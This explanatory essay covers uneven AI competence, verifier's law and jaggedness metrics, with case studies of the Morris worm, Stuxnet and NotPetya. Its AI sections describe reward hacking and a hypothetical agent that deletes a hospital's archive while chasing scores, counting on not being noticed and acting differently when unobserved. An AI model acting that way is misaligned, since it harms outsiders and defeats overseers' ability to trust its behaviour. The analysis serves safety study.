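# What an AI that excels at checkable skills but judges poorly could do wrong

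## Checkable skills, open-ended judgment and the gap between them

Large language models, the artificial intelligence (AI) systems behind products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, have very uneven abilities by human standards. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Claude, a model made by Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had gone unproved for 167 years. An earlier Claude model ran a small shop in Anthropic's office and sold metal cubes at a loss because it had not looked up what they cost, as the policy researcher Helen Toner recounts in *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*. Researchers call such uneven abilities "jagged". *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) traces this usage to a 2023 study of office workers.

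Much of the unevenness is between checkable tasks and open-ended judgment. A checkable task is one whose result a program or a simple test can mark right or wrong, such as writing code that must pass tests, writing a proof that a computer can verify line by line, or designing a molecule that must score well on a predicted property. Open-ended judgment means deciding what people want, how far the effects of an action will reach, whom they may harm, and when to stop or ask, when no automatic test exists. Lopsided competence is great skill at checkable tasks combined with weak open-ended judgment. Jaggedness is a broader term that also covers weaknesses that have little to do with judgment, such as misreading diagrams.

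Whether uneven competence makes an AI system more or less dangerous is an open question, and Morris and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, describe both possibilities. A system with superhuman skill in a narrow field and little common sense might pursue a narrow objective without anticipating the consequences. They call this the "Golem Problem", after the clay servant of Jewish legend. But the same system might be unable to carry out a complex plan across several fields without people to make up for its weaknesses. That dependence would arguably lower the risk of loss of control, in which AI systems act against their operators' wishes and the operators cannot readily stop them. Morris and colleagues offer no data that would settle the question, and they call for research that would provide it.

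### Why training favours work that a program can mark

A sudoku takes a long time to solve and moments to check. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Wei collects similar examples and points out that preparation can make checking easier still. An answer key makes competition mathematics trivial to mark, and good test cases do the same for code. Other tasks take longer to check than to do. Anyone can propose a new diet in a sentence, but finding out whether it helps people would take years.

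The difference matters because developers now train models with reinforcement learning on checkable outcomes. A model attempts a task many times, a scorer (the program or model that decides whether an attempt succeeded) marks each attempt, and training makes higher-scoring behaviour more likely. No person has to read the attempts, so this can be done at very large scale. Karpathy's *Verifiability* gives three conditions for this kind of training: the model must be able to start again from scratch, it must be able to make a great many attempts, and an automated process must reward each one. Wei lists five: people agree on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the score closely tracks real quality, and solutions can be ranked by degree as well as passed or failed.

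Wei draws a "verifier's law" from these conditions, under which the ease of training an AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. This is a rule of thumb, not a measured proportion, but it fits the record of the past few years well. Karpathy allows that skills without an automatic mark can still improve through imitation of human examples, or because practice on something else happens to help, but regards both as weaker routes. One of Wei's conditions is that marks should follow quality closely. When they don't, a model can learn reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend.

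A task can be hard to check for several reasons. *Benchmarking Real Work*, an essay on testing AI systems, separates tasks with unclear goals from tasks with clear goals whose success is hard to confirm, and argues that existing tests include too few of either kind. Some tasks with clear goals are just expensive or slow to check. Someone with enough time can fact-check a long essay, and a business forecast can be compared with the outcome within a year. Developers with money and patience can turn some of this work into training material, so AI skill at it may catch up with skill at easily checked tasks fairly soon.

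Claims that something does not exist are harder to check. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, notes that a person can prove a solution exists by producing one, whereas proving that none exists raises the question of whether anybody has looked hard enough. In mathematics, which is Cook's subject, a certificate sometimes settles the matter. A claim such as "this change to the software harmed nobody outside the company" has no such certificate, and no quick test can confirm it, though a single injured outsider would refute it. Some tasks also cannot be restarted, such as negotiating with real people, because each attempt changes the people involved.

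### Mathematics, security and code in late 2026

Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, released the Riemann proof on 20 November 2026 as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Lean's kernel, a small trusted program, must accept every proof. Because one program may contain bugs, as the Lean developer Breitner (2026) explains in *Riemann con leche*, users also export important proofs to independently written checkers. Checking this proof took very little computing time for a result of its size. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, records that one checker accepted the whole proof in 3 minutes 15 seconds on 64 processor threads, and another in just under 28 minutes on 80.

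The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the result on four grounds. Three were largely mechanical: the code compiled, it proved the stated theorem, and several checkers accepted the proof. The fourth was that the formal statement really is the Riemann hypothesis, which the communities relied on experts in Lean and number theory to vet. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge also describes guiding the search from a simpler mathematical setting, and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The proof had no readable version. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, reports that Alpöge's attempt at one ran past 250,000 pages, and that Alpöge called it an "unreadable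 travesty of slop". No checker exists for whether a mathematician will learn anything from a proof.

Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced on 5 December that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public. Some such findings are easier to check than others. *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), a cryptography blog post, contrasts two earlier discoveries. An attack on a weakened version of HAWK, a digital signature scheme, takes a few hours, so a sceptic can run the code and watch it recover the keys. A faster attack on the AES cipher is harder to check, because even a computer-checked proof would need experts to confirm that the theorem was worded correctly. Deciding whom to tell about the December weaknesses,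 and when, was a different sort of problem, which the companies worked through with the US government.

Software is the clearest example. The 2026 essay *three years of progress in 500 lines of code*, about how models improve, cites the one-week migration of Bun, a popular toolkit for running JavaScript programs, to the programming language Rust. Rewriting an existing program is unusually easy to check automatically, because the old version shows what the new one should do.

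### Five parts of open-ended judgment

"Judgment" is too broad a word to predict anything with, and it helps to split it into five abilities.

Before anything else, an AI has to work out what people want. Instructions leave most things out, and the missing information is often somewhere a model can't access. Toner describes a colleague who manages university grants using awkward websites and partly outdated guidance documents, and who gets by on knowing whom to call. A codebase, by contrast, is text that a developer can paste into a model.

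Judging the scope of an action means estimating which systems and people it will affect, and for how long. A test for a coding task normally checks only the program being repaired, so the score stays the same if the repair breaks something elsewhere.

Weighing harm to outsiders requires more than foreseeing it. A system might foresee that its work will harm strangers and still give that harm too little weight against finishing the job.

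Knowing when to stop or ask requires some sense of one's own uncertainty. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* lists the lack of this sense among the persistent faults of current models, along with inconsistency and susceptibility to manipulative prompts. In one example, researchers at Apple added an irrelevant detail to simple word problems (five of the kiwis were a bit smaller than average). A person unsure whether the small kiwis counted would ask, but every model the researchers tested in 2025 did substantially worse with the added detail.

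Large and lasting harm depends most on the ability to plan against people who respond, because victims, rivals and police all react. Toner counts opposition among the reasons AI works well in some settings and badly in others. A research team using a model wants it to succeed, while a military opponent or a hacker will keep looking for ways to make it fail.

A system may have some of these abilities and lack others. A person's skill at one task is a fair guide to their skill at similar tasks, but *Jagged Intelligence* argues that this inference fails for AI. For example, a model that interprets instructions very well may be unable to judge when to stop.

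### Google DeepMind's proposal for measuring jaggedness

Morris and colleagues propose to put a number on unevenness, with human performance as the yardstick. For each task they take the model's score, subtract the human average and divide by the human standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's scores vary. The result, z, is the number of standard deviations by which the model beats or trails people. They cap z at some limit, for instance 3 in either direction, so that one wildly superhuman score cannot swamp the rest. The list of z values is the model's jaggedness profile. The jaggedness index, J, is the standard deviation of that list:

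J = √[ (1/N) × Σ (zᵢ − z̄)² ]

where N is the number of tasks and z̄ the average z. A model that beats people by the same margin everywhere gets a J of 0, and so does one that trails them by the same margin everywhere.

The worked example compares two generations of Google's Gemini on two tests. On the AIME 2025 mathematics competition, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.20 against a human average of 6.24 and a standard deviation of 3.5, for a z value of 1.99. On ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, it scored 41% against 64.2% for humans, for a z value of −1.02. Together these gave a J of 1.50. Gemini 3 Pro scored 14.25 on AIME and 75% on ARC-AGI-1, for z values of 2.29 and 0.47. J fell to 0.91, so by this measure Gemini had become smoother.

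The paper acknowledges that its example only illustrates the method. The fall in J doesn't show a gain in judgment, because both tests have answers that a program can mark, so the figures show one checkable skill catching up with another. The competition also has a top score of 15, which corresponds to a z of 2.50. Gemini 3 Pro had almost reached it, and after that point any progress on the puzzles shrinks J even if the model's real lead in mathematics is still growing. J also ignores which abilities are stronger, so a system with good judgment that cannot code could have the same J as an excellent coder with poor judgment. The profile is the more useful half of the proposal, provided somebody can add rows for abilities such as knowing when to ask, which are the hardest to score.

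### Three explanations for one harmful act

Suppose a company tells an agent, an AI model that takes actions with tools over many steps, to cut its storage bill, and the agent deletes an archive that a hospital elsewhere depends on. The agent may have been unable to judge the act, with no way to connect the archive to anyone outside the company. Or it may have judged correctly but acted anyway. In a separate conversation, the same model might explain clearly why nobody should delete a hospital's records, yet that reasoning doesn't affect what it does halfway through a job. A third possibility is that it judged well but pursued an unwanted goal. Training might have left it pursuing high scores, for example, and it foresaw both the hospital's loss and that no one was likely to notice until after it had been scored.

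These explanations lead to different forecasts. If the agent could not judge the act, adding the note "a hospital uses this" should prevent the deletion, its errors should hurt its own operator about as often as strangers, and a model with better judgment should do less damage. If the agent judged correctly but acted anyway, the note will change little, because the model could already produce the relevant fact. A forced pause before any deletion might help, as might training that rewards restraint. If the agent was serving an unwanted goal, better judgment makes the harm worse. Its harmful acts would consistently advance that goal and happen mostly where nobody was watching, and good behavior during a test would be poor evidence of how it would behave afterwards.

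A single deletion looks the same in all three cases. To tell them apart, researchers need to run repeated trials, varying what they tell the model and whether anyone seems to be watching.

### Catastrophe, misuse, mistakes and misalignment

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), another Google DeepMind paper, covers only "severe harm", meaning incidents that significantly harm humanity. A slightly more concrete version of that standard defines a catastrophe as an event that kills people on a large scale or causes the long-term loss of something whole countries depend on, such as power, payments or medical care. A ruined company or a wiped archive falls well short of that, though it may show how something larger could begin.

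Shah and colleagues classify the ways AI can cause harm mostly by who intends the harm or knows about it. In misuse, a user deliberately directs the AI to cause harm. In misalignment, the AI knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend. In a mistake, the AI does not know that its outputs will lead to harm. In their example, an agent running a power grid causes an outage by overloading a line that it does not know needs maintenance. They also include structural risks, which arise among many people, organisations and systems, with no single one at fault.

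An agent that could not judge its act has made a mistake in this sense. The notion of knowing here is very broad, however, and includes "instinctive" biases from training as well as harm that the AI doesn't try to hide. An agent that judged its act correctly but went ahead anyway therefore counts as misaligned, as does one that pursues an unwanted goal, although the two need different remedies. Misuse can occur in any of these cases, since a person who means harm can supply the purpose and much of the judgment and need the AI only for its skill.

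Shah and colleagues consider severe harm from mistakes significantly less likely than severe harm from misuse or misalignment, and leave mistakes out of the rest of their plan. They argue that ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, has already made severe harm from human mistakes extremely rare. This is a serious argument, especially since it concerns only severe harm, but it applies less well to an AI whose judgment lags behind its checkable skills. People mostly make mistakes at human speed, near colleagues who may notice. The paper also defines a mistake as a short sequence of outputs, whereas an agent may act for days. The first remedy it suggests is more capable AI, which helps only if the AI's judgment improves. An AI that codes faster but is no better at judging the scope of its task can make larger mistakes.

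### A hypothesis about systems that keep changing

Lopsided competence is a hypothesis about particular models at a particular time, and the weak side is improving. The clearest small demonstration is *three years of progress in 500 lines of code*, which tested whether 12 models, from GPT-3 to GPT-5.6, could reproduce an experiment from a 2018 safety paper. In the experiment, two programs argue over which digit an image shows, and a judge sees only six of its pixels. Almost every attempt before GPT-5 failed when graded as right or wrong, so the ability seemed to arrive at once, but scores against a list of 14 requirements had been improving since GPT-3.5. Some of the later failures came from tiny mistakes, such as a missing minus sign that made the two programs cooperate instead of compete.

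Judgment might be improving in the same hidden way, but the evidence is thin. It comes from one task with three attempts per model, and the author could list 14 requirements for that task in advance. Nobody has such a list for weighing harm to strangers. *Jagged Intelligence* quotes an opposing view from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who said that models generalise "dramatically worse than people" and called the problem fundamental. Morris and colleagues expect jaggedness to last but grant that it could be an artefact of the present stage. Toner gives four reasons it may last: some tasks are harder to check than others, some context is hard to put into text, some tasks involve opponents, and some require physical work. Toner adds that none of these rules out AI eventually surpassing people at most or all things, and the order in which abilities arrive may matter as much as where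 they end up.

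## The Morris worm of 1988

Software combined technical power with poor judgment of scope long before language models existed. In older programs that judgment came from a person, who had to decide in advance how far the program would go and write the decision into the code. Robert Tappan Morris (not the Morris of the Google DeepMind paper) misjudged this badly in 1988, when he was a first-year doctoral student in computer science at Cornell University. On the evening of 2 November he released a worm, a program that runs on its own and copies itself from one computer to the next. The Internet then linked about 60,000 computers at universities, companies, government laboratories and military sites. By the next morning many of them were running so many copies of the worm that their owners could hardly use them.

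### What Morris wanted

*United States v. Morris* (1991), the Second Circuit's ruling on Morris's appeal, gives the fullest account of his plan. He wanted to show how weak security was on computer networks. The worm was meant to spread widely without drawing attention, using so little computing time that it wouldn't disrupt anyone's work. He also made it hard for other programmers to detect, read or remove.

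Morris offered no such account at the time. He refused an interview with the commission that Cornell appointed, which had to speculate about his reasons, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Panel Gives Report on Computer Prank*. Others could judge his intent only from the program. Eugene Spafford, a computer scientist at Purdue University, studied reconstructions of the code within weeks. Spafford (1988), in *The Internet Worm Program*, judged the worm benign in intent because it destroyed no files and sent nothing but copies of itself out of the machines it entered. Spafford (1991), in *The Internet Worm Incident*, was more cautious and allowed that the author may have meant to clog the network. The safeguards that Morris built into the worm make this unlikely.

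### One copy in seven

To go unnoticed, the worm had to keep to about one copy per machine, because several copies would slow a computer down and eventually crash it. So a newly arrived copy checked whether the machine already had one, and if it did, one of the two was supposed to quit.

An administrator who knew about the check could defeat it with a decoy that always answered "yes, there is a copy here". Morris foresaw this and added an exception. According to the Second Circuit, the worm copied itself anyway every seventh time it received a "yes". Spafford, working from the code, describes a slightly different rule, in which one new copy in seven skipped the check and never took part in later reducing the number of copies. He calls these copies "immortal". On either description, about one new copy in seven stayed, however many were already there.

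Morris also expected shutdowns to clear away extra copies of the worm before they mattered. Shutting a computer down killed every copy on it, and people typically did that once every week or two.

The exception was a poor tradeoff even judged by its purpose. It protected the worm against administrators who had already discovered it and understood how it worked, but it put extra copies on every machine, including those where nobody suspected anything.

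### How the copies pile up

How high that price was depends on how often new copies arrive. Suppose a machine has one copy, *r* more arrive each hour, one in seven of them stays, and the rest quit at once. After *t* hours the number of copies is

copies = 1 + (r × t) / 7

| Assumed arrivals | Copies after 12 hours | Copies after a week |
|---|---|---|
| One a day | about 1 | 2 |
| One an hour | about 3 | 25 |
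| 30 an hour | about 52 | 721 |

The design works when one copy arrives a day, since the machine has only two copies by its weekly shutdown and probably nobody notices. At 30 arrivals an hour, the machine is overloaded before the night is over, and the shutdown rule has practically no effect.

Thirty an hour is realistic. Spafford records that one machine in the physics department of the University of Chicago logged more than 225 infection attempts between midnight and 7:30 a.m., all from computers at Cornell. The log doesn't show how many would have succeeded, but if all of them had, about 32 extra copies would have been running by 7:30.

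The formula also understates the problem with Morris's design, because it assumes a steady arrival rate. Every copy that stays goes on to visit other machines, so arrivals increase as copies accumulate. Suppose each copy makes seven visits an hour to machines that already have the worm. One of the seven stays, so the number of copies doubles every hour, and after five hours the average machine has 32. Letting fewer copies stay would only have slowed the growth. With one in 70 staying, the number grows by a tenth each hour, which makes about ten copies per machine after a day and nearly a hundred after two. Morris needed a limit, such as a date on which every copy quit, which would have ended the growth at any arrival rate. Stuxnet, a later worm, carried deliberate limits on its spread.

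In practice more than one in seven stayed, because the check was faulty. Eichin and Rochlis (1989), who were on the team that analyzed the worm at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), found in *With Microscope and Tweezers* that copies arriving within seconds of each other could fail to make contact and then run indefinitely. The same could happen on a slow or heavily loaded machine, where the exchange between copies timed out, so the check worked worst where it was most needed. Even a copy that lost the exchange finished a long round of work before it quit. Spafford thinks the one-in-seven rule was probably the main cause of the overloading, while Eichin and Rochlis stress the faults in the check. Nobody measured how much each contributed.

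### The night of 2 November

The worm was running by about 6 p.m. Eastern time. According to Spafford's chronology, it had reached Stanford by 9 p.m. and an hour later was at the University of California, Berkeley, where two staff members almost immediately noticed an unusual load on a machine.

Administrators tracked the worm's effect by the load average, which is roughly the number of programs waiting for a turn on the processor. On a machine that connected a site to the network, the load at night was normally below 10. Princeton's main computer reached a load of 68 and crashed. The worm reached the University of Utah at 11:49 p.m., and the load there climbed to 100 within the hour.

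Clearing a machine did little good while its neighbours still had the worm. Seeley's *Tour of the Worm* (1989), a log of events at Utah, shows reinfection driving the load on the department's main computer to 27, when an administrator shut the machine down. Morris had counted on such shutdowns to keep the number of copies low. This one removed the copies, but new ones arrived as soon as the machine came back. Half an hour after the shutdown, the load was 37, although the administrator was killing copies continuously.

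The overload also made its cause harder to identify. On Thursday morning the machines at Purdue were so slow that Spafford could not read the email in which a Berkeley programmer explained the worm. He took the slowness for a recurring hardware fault and asked for a restart.

### A warning that came too late

Morris soon saw that the worm was multiplying much faster than he had expected. He couldn't stop it directly because the code had no mechanism for doing so. He phoned a friend at Harvard, Andy Sudduth, and at 3:34 on Thursday morning Sudduth posted an anonymous warning to a mailing list for people who worked on the network. The warning gave three brief steps for stopping the worm and ended with the hope that it was all a hoax.

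Eichin and Rochlis write that the message sat for 20 hours on a relay computer and took another 6 to reach MIT, but the time stamps they reproduce show that it arrived at 5:59 a.m. on Saturday, just over 50 hours after Sudduth posted it. By Friday evening most sites had already removed the worm, according to the US General Accounting Office (GAO), which investigated the incident for Congress and reported in June 1989.

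The relay was offline for most of the crisis. Many sites had also shut down their mail service because the worm was using it to spread, which cut them off from instructions for removing it. Morris's only way to recall the worm depended on the network it was overloading. A group of OpenAI agents later similarly overloaded a service they depended on.

Programmers at Berkeley, MIT, Purdue and elsewhere stopped the worm by capturing copies, working out what the program did and sending each other repairs, often by telephone. Berkeley published its first set of countermeasures by 5 a.m. on Thursday, less than 12 hours after the release. No organisation then existed to coordinate the response, which Spafford credits to an informal network of acquaintances. Stray copies went on trying to infect machines until early December.

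### Six thousand machines, more or less

The usual estimate of about 6,000 infected computers comes from a television interview at MIT. On Thursday evening, two officials there told a Boston news crew that the Internet had 60,000 computers and that the worm had infected perhaps 10% of MIT's 2,000. Eichin and Rochlis call that rate "a pure guess". Reporters applied it to all 60,000 computers, and some then wrote that the worm had hit "at least" 6,000 machines.

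The true figure was probably lower. MIT's share of vulnerable machines was a poor guide to other sites, because the worm could run on only two families of computer. The GAO found no official count, but cites a Harvard researcher who questioned users over the network and estimated between 1,000 and 3,000 infected machines. Spafford estimates that the worm infected less than 5% of the network, which is also fewer than 3,000 machines.

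Cost estimates vary far more. The same Harvard researcher put total losses between $100,000 and $10 million. The bottom of that range looks too low, since NASA's Ames Research Center and the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory alone estimated their losses at $72,500 and $100,000. The Second Circuit gives a range of $200 to more than $53,000 per installation, which doesn't fit those two figures either. *WORM Commision Finds Morris Responsible* (Geymont, 1989) reports that Cornell's commission dismissed an estimate of $96 million as grossly exaggerated and self-serving. Nearly all the cost was staff time. The worm did no lasting damage to files or data and was far from a catastrophe.

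### What Morris tested and what he misjudged

Morris tested part of his program. Cornell's mail logs, which Eichin and Rochlis cite, record trials of one of its ways into other computers from 19 October, with a burst of further attempts on 29 October. Such a trial has a clear result, because the program either gets in or fails, but it can't show what happens when thousands of copies keep visiting the same machines. Spafford found little sign of testing in the code and grants that a test of the whole system would have been difficult. But Morris could have seen the danger without one. By the formula above, his plan held only if a machine received a few visits a day at most, and he had no good reason to expect so few from a program he had built to spread as widely as possible.

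The worm is an imperfect example of high skill with poor judgment, because the skill was uneven too. Spafford calls the code mediocre, with functions that receive the wrong number of inputs and errors that go unchecked, though it also shows sophisticated knowledge of networks. A program that copies itself can do harm at scale if it works just well enough to keep spreading. After that, the outcome depends on whatever limits its author gave it.

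Observers disagreed about what sort of failure this was. Spafford concluded that the worm's author had not understood how it would spread, because someone indifferent to its growth would not have written code to restrain it. Cornell's commission was harsher. *Cornell Panel Concludes Morris Responsible For Computer Worm* (Meredith, 1989) reports that the commission described "a juvenile act that ignored the clear potential consequences". The evidence, including Morris's attempt to send a warning, favours Spafford on the rate of growth, and better arithmetic would have corrected that error. The commission is more persuasive on the decision to release the worm at all, which better arithmetic would not have changed. Morris knew that the worm would enter computers whose owners had not agreed to it, and he released it from a machine at MIT to disguise where it came from.

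In 1990 a jury found Morris guilty, which made him the first person convicted under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, according to *The Morris Worm*, a history by the Federal Bureau of Investigation. He received three years of probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050. On appeal he argued that prosecutors had to prove he meant to cause a loss. The Second Circuit upheld the conviction, ruling that he had to intend the unauthorised access but not the damage that followed.

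Morris's mistake about how fast the worm would multiply also made it easier to stop. Eichin and Rochlis regard the faulty check as critical to its "failure", because reinfection slowed machines so much that people noticed and fought back within hours. Experts told the GAO that a slightly improved program could have stayed hidden for weeks while altering files. If Morris had understood the worm's growth better, it would have caused much less disruption that night, but a malicious author with that understanding could have done far more harm before anyone noticed.

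## Stuxnet and NotPetya

Morris worked alone and miscalculated. Stuxnet and NotPetya, two later programs that also copied themselves between computers, came from teams with government money and staff. Stuxnet, which antivirus researchers found in 2010, sabotaged machinery at a uranium plant in Iran. Journalists citing unnamed officials attribute it to the United States and Israel, though neither government has formally acknowledged it. In June 2017, NotPetya wrecked computers in Ukraine and then in many other countries. Several governments blame the Russian military.

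Both programs spread far beyond their main targets. Stuxnet infected about 100,000 computers but left nearly all of them working. NotPetya did billions of dollars of damage, much of it to businesses and hospitals that had no part in Russia's conflict with Ukraine.

### Stuxnet's target

The plant at Natanz enriches uranium in centrifuges, tall cylinders that spin uranium gas very fast to separate out the form that reactors and bombs need. Thousands of them run at once, and small computers called industrial controllers set their speed. Stuxnet spread between Windows computers until it reached one that engineers used to program those controllers. It then changed the controllers' instructions so that the centrifuges ran at harmful speeds, and hid the change from the operators.

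Stuxnet's makers probably intended to damage the plant gradually rather than destroy it all at once. In *To Kill a Centrifuge*, the industrial security specialist Langner (2013) calls Stuxnet a low-yield weapon, meant to wear centrifuges out early and make Iran's engineers doubt their own equipment. An early version monitored the centrifuges so that it could stop before causing a disaster that would have revealed it. Destroying all the running centrifuges at once would also have gained little, because in the summer of 2010 Iran was running about 4,000 and had another 5,000 in stock.

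### The limits in the code

The most important limit on Stuxnet was that its sabotage routine ran only on specific equipment. According to a February 2011 dossier by the security company Symantec, the routine required a particular model of controller, connected to at least 33 motor drives from either of two manufacturers, one in Tehran and one in Finland. The motors also had to be turning within a certain range of speeds.

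Other limits restricted how Stuxnet spread. A copy on a USB stick deleted itself once it had infected three computers, and an infected computer passed Stuxnet to new sticks for only 21 days. Langner adds that Stuxnet never tried random internet addresses and moved only between computers on the same network or between people who exchanged files.

Stuxnet was also programmed to stop infecting new machines after 24 June 2012, a limit that Morris's worm had lacked. But the limit applied only to copying. Langner found nothing in the code that could remove the sabotage routine from a controller that already had it, so the makers had no technical way to call off the attack at the plant.

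Stuxnet's makers were stricter about copying at first. *Stuxnet 0.5*, by McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues, describes a version that was in circulation by November 2007 and spread only through project files for the controllers' programming software, so it could not infect a computer without that software. The versions of 2009 and 2010 could infect almost any Windows computer they reached. Langner guesses that the makers had lost touch with the people who used to carry the program into the plant, knowingly or not, and needed it to get there on its own. They loosened the limits on where Stuxnet could spread but kept tight limits on what it could do there.

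### How it reached 100,000 computers

Each copy of Stuxnet kept a record of the computers it had passed through. Symantec used these records from 3,280 samples to trace about 12,000 infections back to ten starting points at five organisations, all with a presence in Iran. The infections were spread over 1,800 computer domains, or roughly 1,800 separate organisations or networks. By 29 September 2010 Symantec had counted about 100,000 infected computers in more than 155 countries, roughly 60% of them in Iran. The true total was probably higher, because the count included only machines that could contact the makers' servers.

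Langner argues that Stuxnet spread beyond Natanz through contractors who also worked for other clients. They plugged their laptops into those clients' networks, other contractors picked up the infection there, and remote connections between offices carried it across borders. Every step took place between people who trusted each other, as the limits on its spread required. This explanation is more convincing than the popular story that a programming error let Stuxnet escape from Natanz on an engineer's laptop. Langner rejects that story because an infected controller held only the sabotage routine, not the code that made copies, so it could not have infected a laptop.

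The limit of three computers per USB stick sounds strict, but it capped the number of copies from each stick and did nothing about the number of sticks. Suppose each infected computer passes Stuxnet to one stick, and each stick infects its full three computers. Ten starting points lead to 30 new infections, then 90, then 270. After eight rounds the total is

10 × (1 + 3 + 3² + … + 3⁸) = 98,410

which happens to be close to Symantec's count. The real spread was messier than this. Most of the chains that Symantec reconstructed ran from one computer to just one other, partly because of the limits and probably more because so many samples were missing. Copying over office networks added infections that involved no stick at all. Still, the sum shows how little a per-stick limit guarantees about the total. Cert-IST's *The Stuxnet worm (continued)* makes a similar point about the routes of infection.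 Each should have kept the program within one site, yet together they carried it around the world.

Analysts disagree about whether Stuxnet's makers expected it to spread beyond its target. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, write that it seems to have spread unintentionally. Symantec calls the outside infections side effects, but allows that the makers may have accepted them as necessary. Langner thinks the makers expected and accepted the spread, because Stuxnet sent them the address and basic set-up of each infected machine. These reports are weaker evidence than Langner suggests, since makers who expected only a few infections would also want to know where they were. But the makers could use the reports to watch the spread as it happened, and the March 2010 variant, which accounts for 69% of the infections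 Symantec traced, was followed by a nearly identical one in April.

### Discovery, and the damage outside Iran

Someone had submitted a sample of the early version to a public virus-checking site in 2007, but no antivirus company understood it. The later versions were much easier to notice because they used several previously unreported Windows flaws and stolen digital certificates, a combination that Langner says would make any antivirus researcher look more closely. VirusBlokAda, a little-known Belarusian company, reported the program in June 2010, and within weeks specialists in several countries were analyzing it. In August Iran blocked connections to the makers' servers, which ended whatever control they still had over the program.

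Stuxnet's spread therefore ended its makers' secrecy but did fairly little harm to the owners of the infected computers. Schneier, a security technologist, explained in 2010 that Stuxnet did nothing if it didn't find the controllers it targeted. By then Siemens, which made the controllers, had reported 14 infected control systems, many of them in Germany. Nobody has shown that Stuxnet damaged industrial machinery outside Iran. Owners still had to find and remove it, and Microsoft had to fix the flaws it used.

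The limits that Stuxnet's makers wrote into its code could not stop people who received a copy from studying it and learning from it. Langner thinks Stuxnet's methods will outlast its effect on Natanz because others can adapt them for different plants. Albright and colleagues warned in December 2010 that a modified version might shut down large parts of a power grid.

### How many centrifuges Iran lost

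The usual estimate is that Stuxnet destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges. Albright and colleagues, at the Institute for Science and International Security in Washington, based this estimate on inspectors' reports, which show that Iran removed and replaced roughly that many in late 2009 or early 2010. This was over a tenth of the 8,692 installed at the peak.

They called Stuxnet a reasonable but unproven explanation. One motor speed in the code matches the standard speed of Iran's centrifuges almost exactly, and Iran's president at the time, Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, admitted that hostile software had caused problems for "a limited number" of them. But the researchers could not confirm that the plant used the drives that the code looked for. Iran's centrifuges also broke often without sabotage. Officials close to the inspectors put normal failures at up to 10% a year, or about 870 centrifuges for a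 plant of that size. The loss was unusual mainly because it happened within a few months and largely in one part of the plant.

Estimates of the delay to Iran's programme vary more. Langner put it at two years. At the end of 2010 his company, The Langner Group, also thought Stuxnet had damaged many more machines than the institute estimated. The institute later concluded, in a report quoted by the Iran Times, that Stuxnet slowed the plant's expansion but did not delay the build-up of enriched uranium. Daily Alert's *Iran's Natanz Nuclear Facility Recovered Quickly from Stuxnet Cyberattack* (2011) describes hundreds of replacement machines arriving soon after the losses. The inspectors' output figures support the institute's conclusion, although they can't show how much uranium Iran would have enriched without Stuxnet. On either account, very precise sabotage by well-funded experts had a modest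 effect.

### NotPetya's path out of Ukraine

NotPetya started in Ukraine but also reached victims elsewhere. Baglow reports in *UK Foreign Office Condemns Russia For NotPetya* that the attackers hid it in an update to Ukrainian tax software. Companies in Ukraine used the software, M.E.Doc, for their accounts and tax returns. The firms that received the update on 27 June 2017 trusted the software and knew its supplier.

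From there NotPetya copied itself through each company's internal network, which in a multinational often connected the accounts department in Ukraine to offices on other continents. Even computers with current security updates were at risk, according to the trade publication SmarterMSP. Like ransomware, NotPetya locked the data on the machines it reached and displayed a demand for money. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre judged that the demand was a disguise and that the main purpose was to disrupt, according to Wired-Gov's *Russian military ‘almost certainly’ responsible for destructive 2017 cyber attack*.

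Ukraine suffered most. The Australian Government lists banking, power, airports and the metro among the services that NotPetya interrupted there. Outside Ukraine, the Danish shipping company Maersk lost about $300 million and had ports closed around the world, according to Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018). Maersk recovered partly by luck. According to SmarterMSP's retelling of the journalist Andy Greenberg's account, one backup survived only because a power cut in Ghana had taken it offline before the attack, and staff had to fly it back.

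Washington Free Beacon's *White House*, a news report from February 2018, lists the American drugmaker Merck and the delivery company FedEx among NotPetya's other victims. US officials said at a briefing that year, reproduced by The American Presidency Project, that the attack had significantly disrupted the production of medicines. It also hit Heritage Valley, a health system in western Pennsylvania with two hospitals. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* (2020), Heritage Valley lost the computers it relied on for surgery, cardiology and radiology for about a week, and its administrative systems for almost a month. Staff could not see patients' histories or laboratory results. The department called this a threat to public health and safety. The harm was local and temporary, but it came closer to a catastrophe than anything Morris's worm or Stuxnet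 did.

### Ten billion dollars

The most quoted estimate of NotPetya's total damage is $10 billion. It comes from Greenberg's 2018 *Wired* article, which attributes the figure to a White House assessment and says that Tom Bossert, the president's homeland security adviser at the time of the attack, confirmed it. Nobody has published the calculation. The White House statement of February 2018 says only "billions of dollars".

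The losses that companies disclosed add up to much less than $10 billion. The Washington Free Beacon counted a little over $1.2 billion. According to the later US indictment, three victims (Heritage Valley, a FedEx subsidiary and a large American drugmaker) lost a combined total of nearly $1 billion. Adding Maersk's $300 million brings the sum to about $1.3 billion, or an eighth of the $10 billion figure. Thousands of smaller victims, and customers whose goods sat in closed ports, could account for much of the rest, but the $10 billion figure is best read as an informed guess at the scale.

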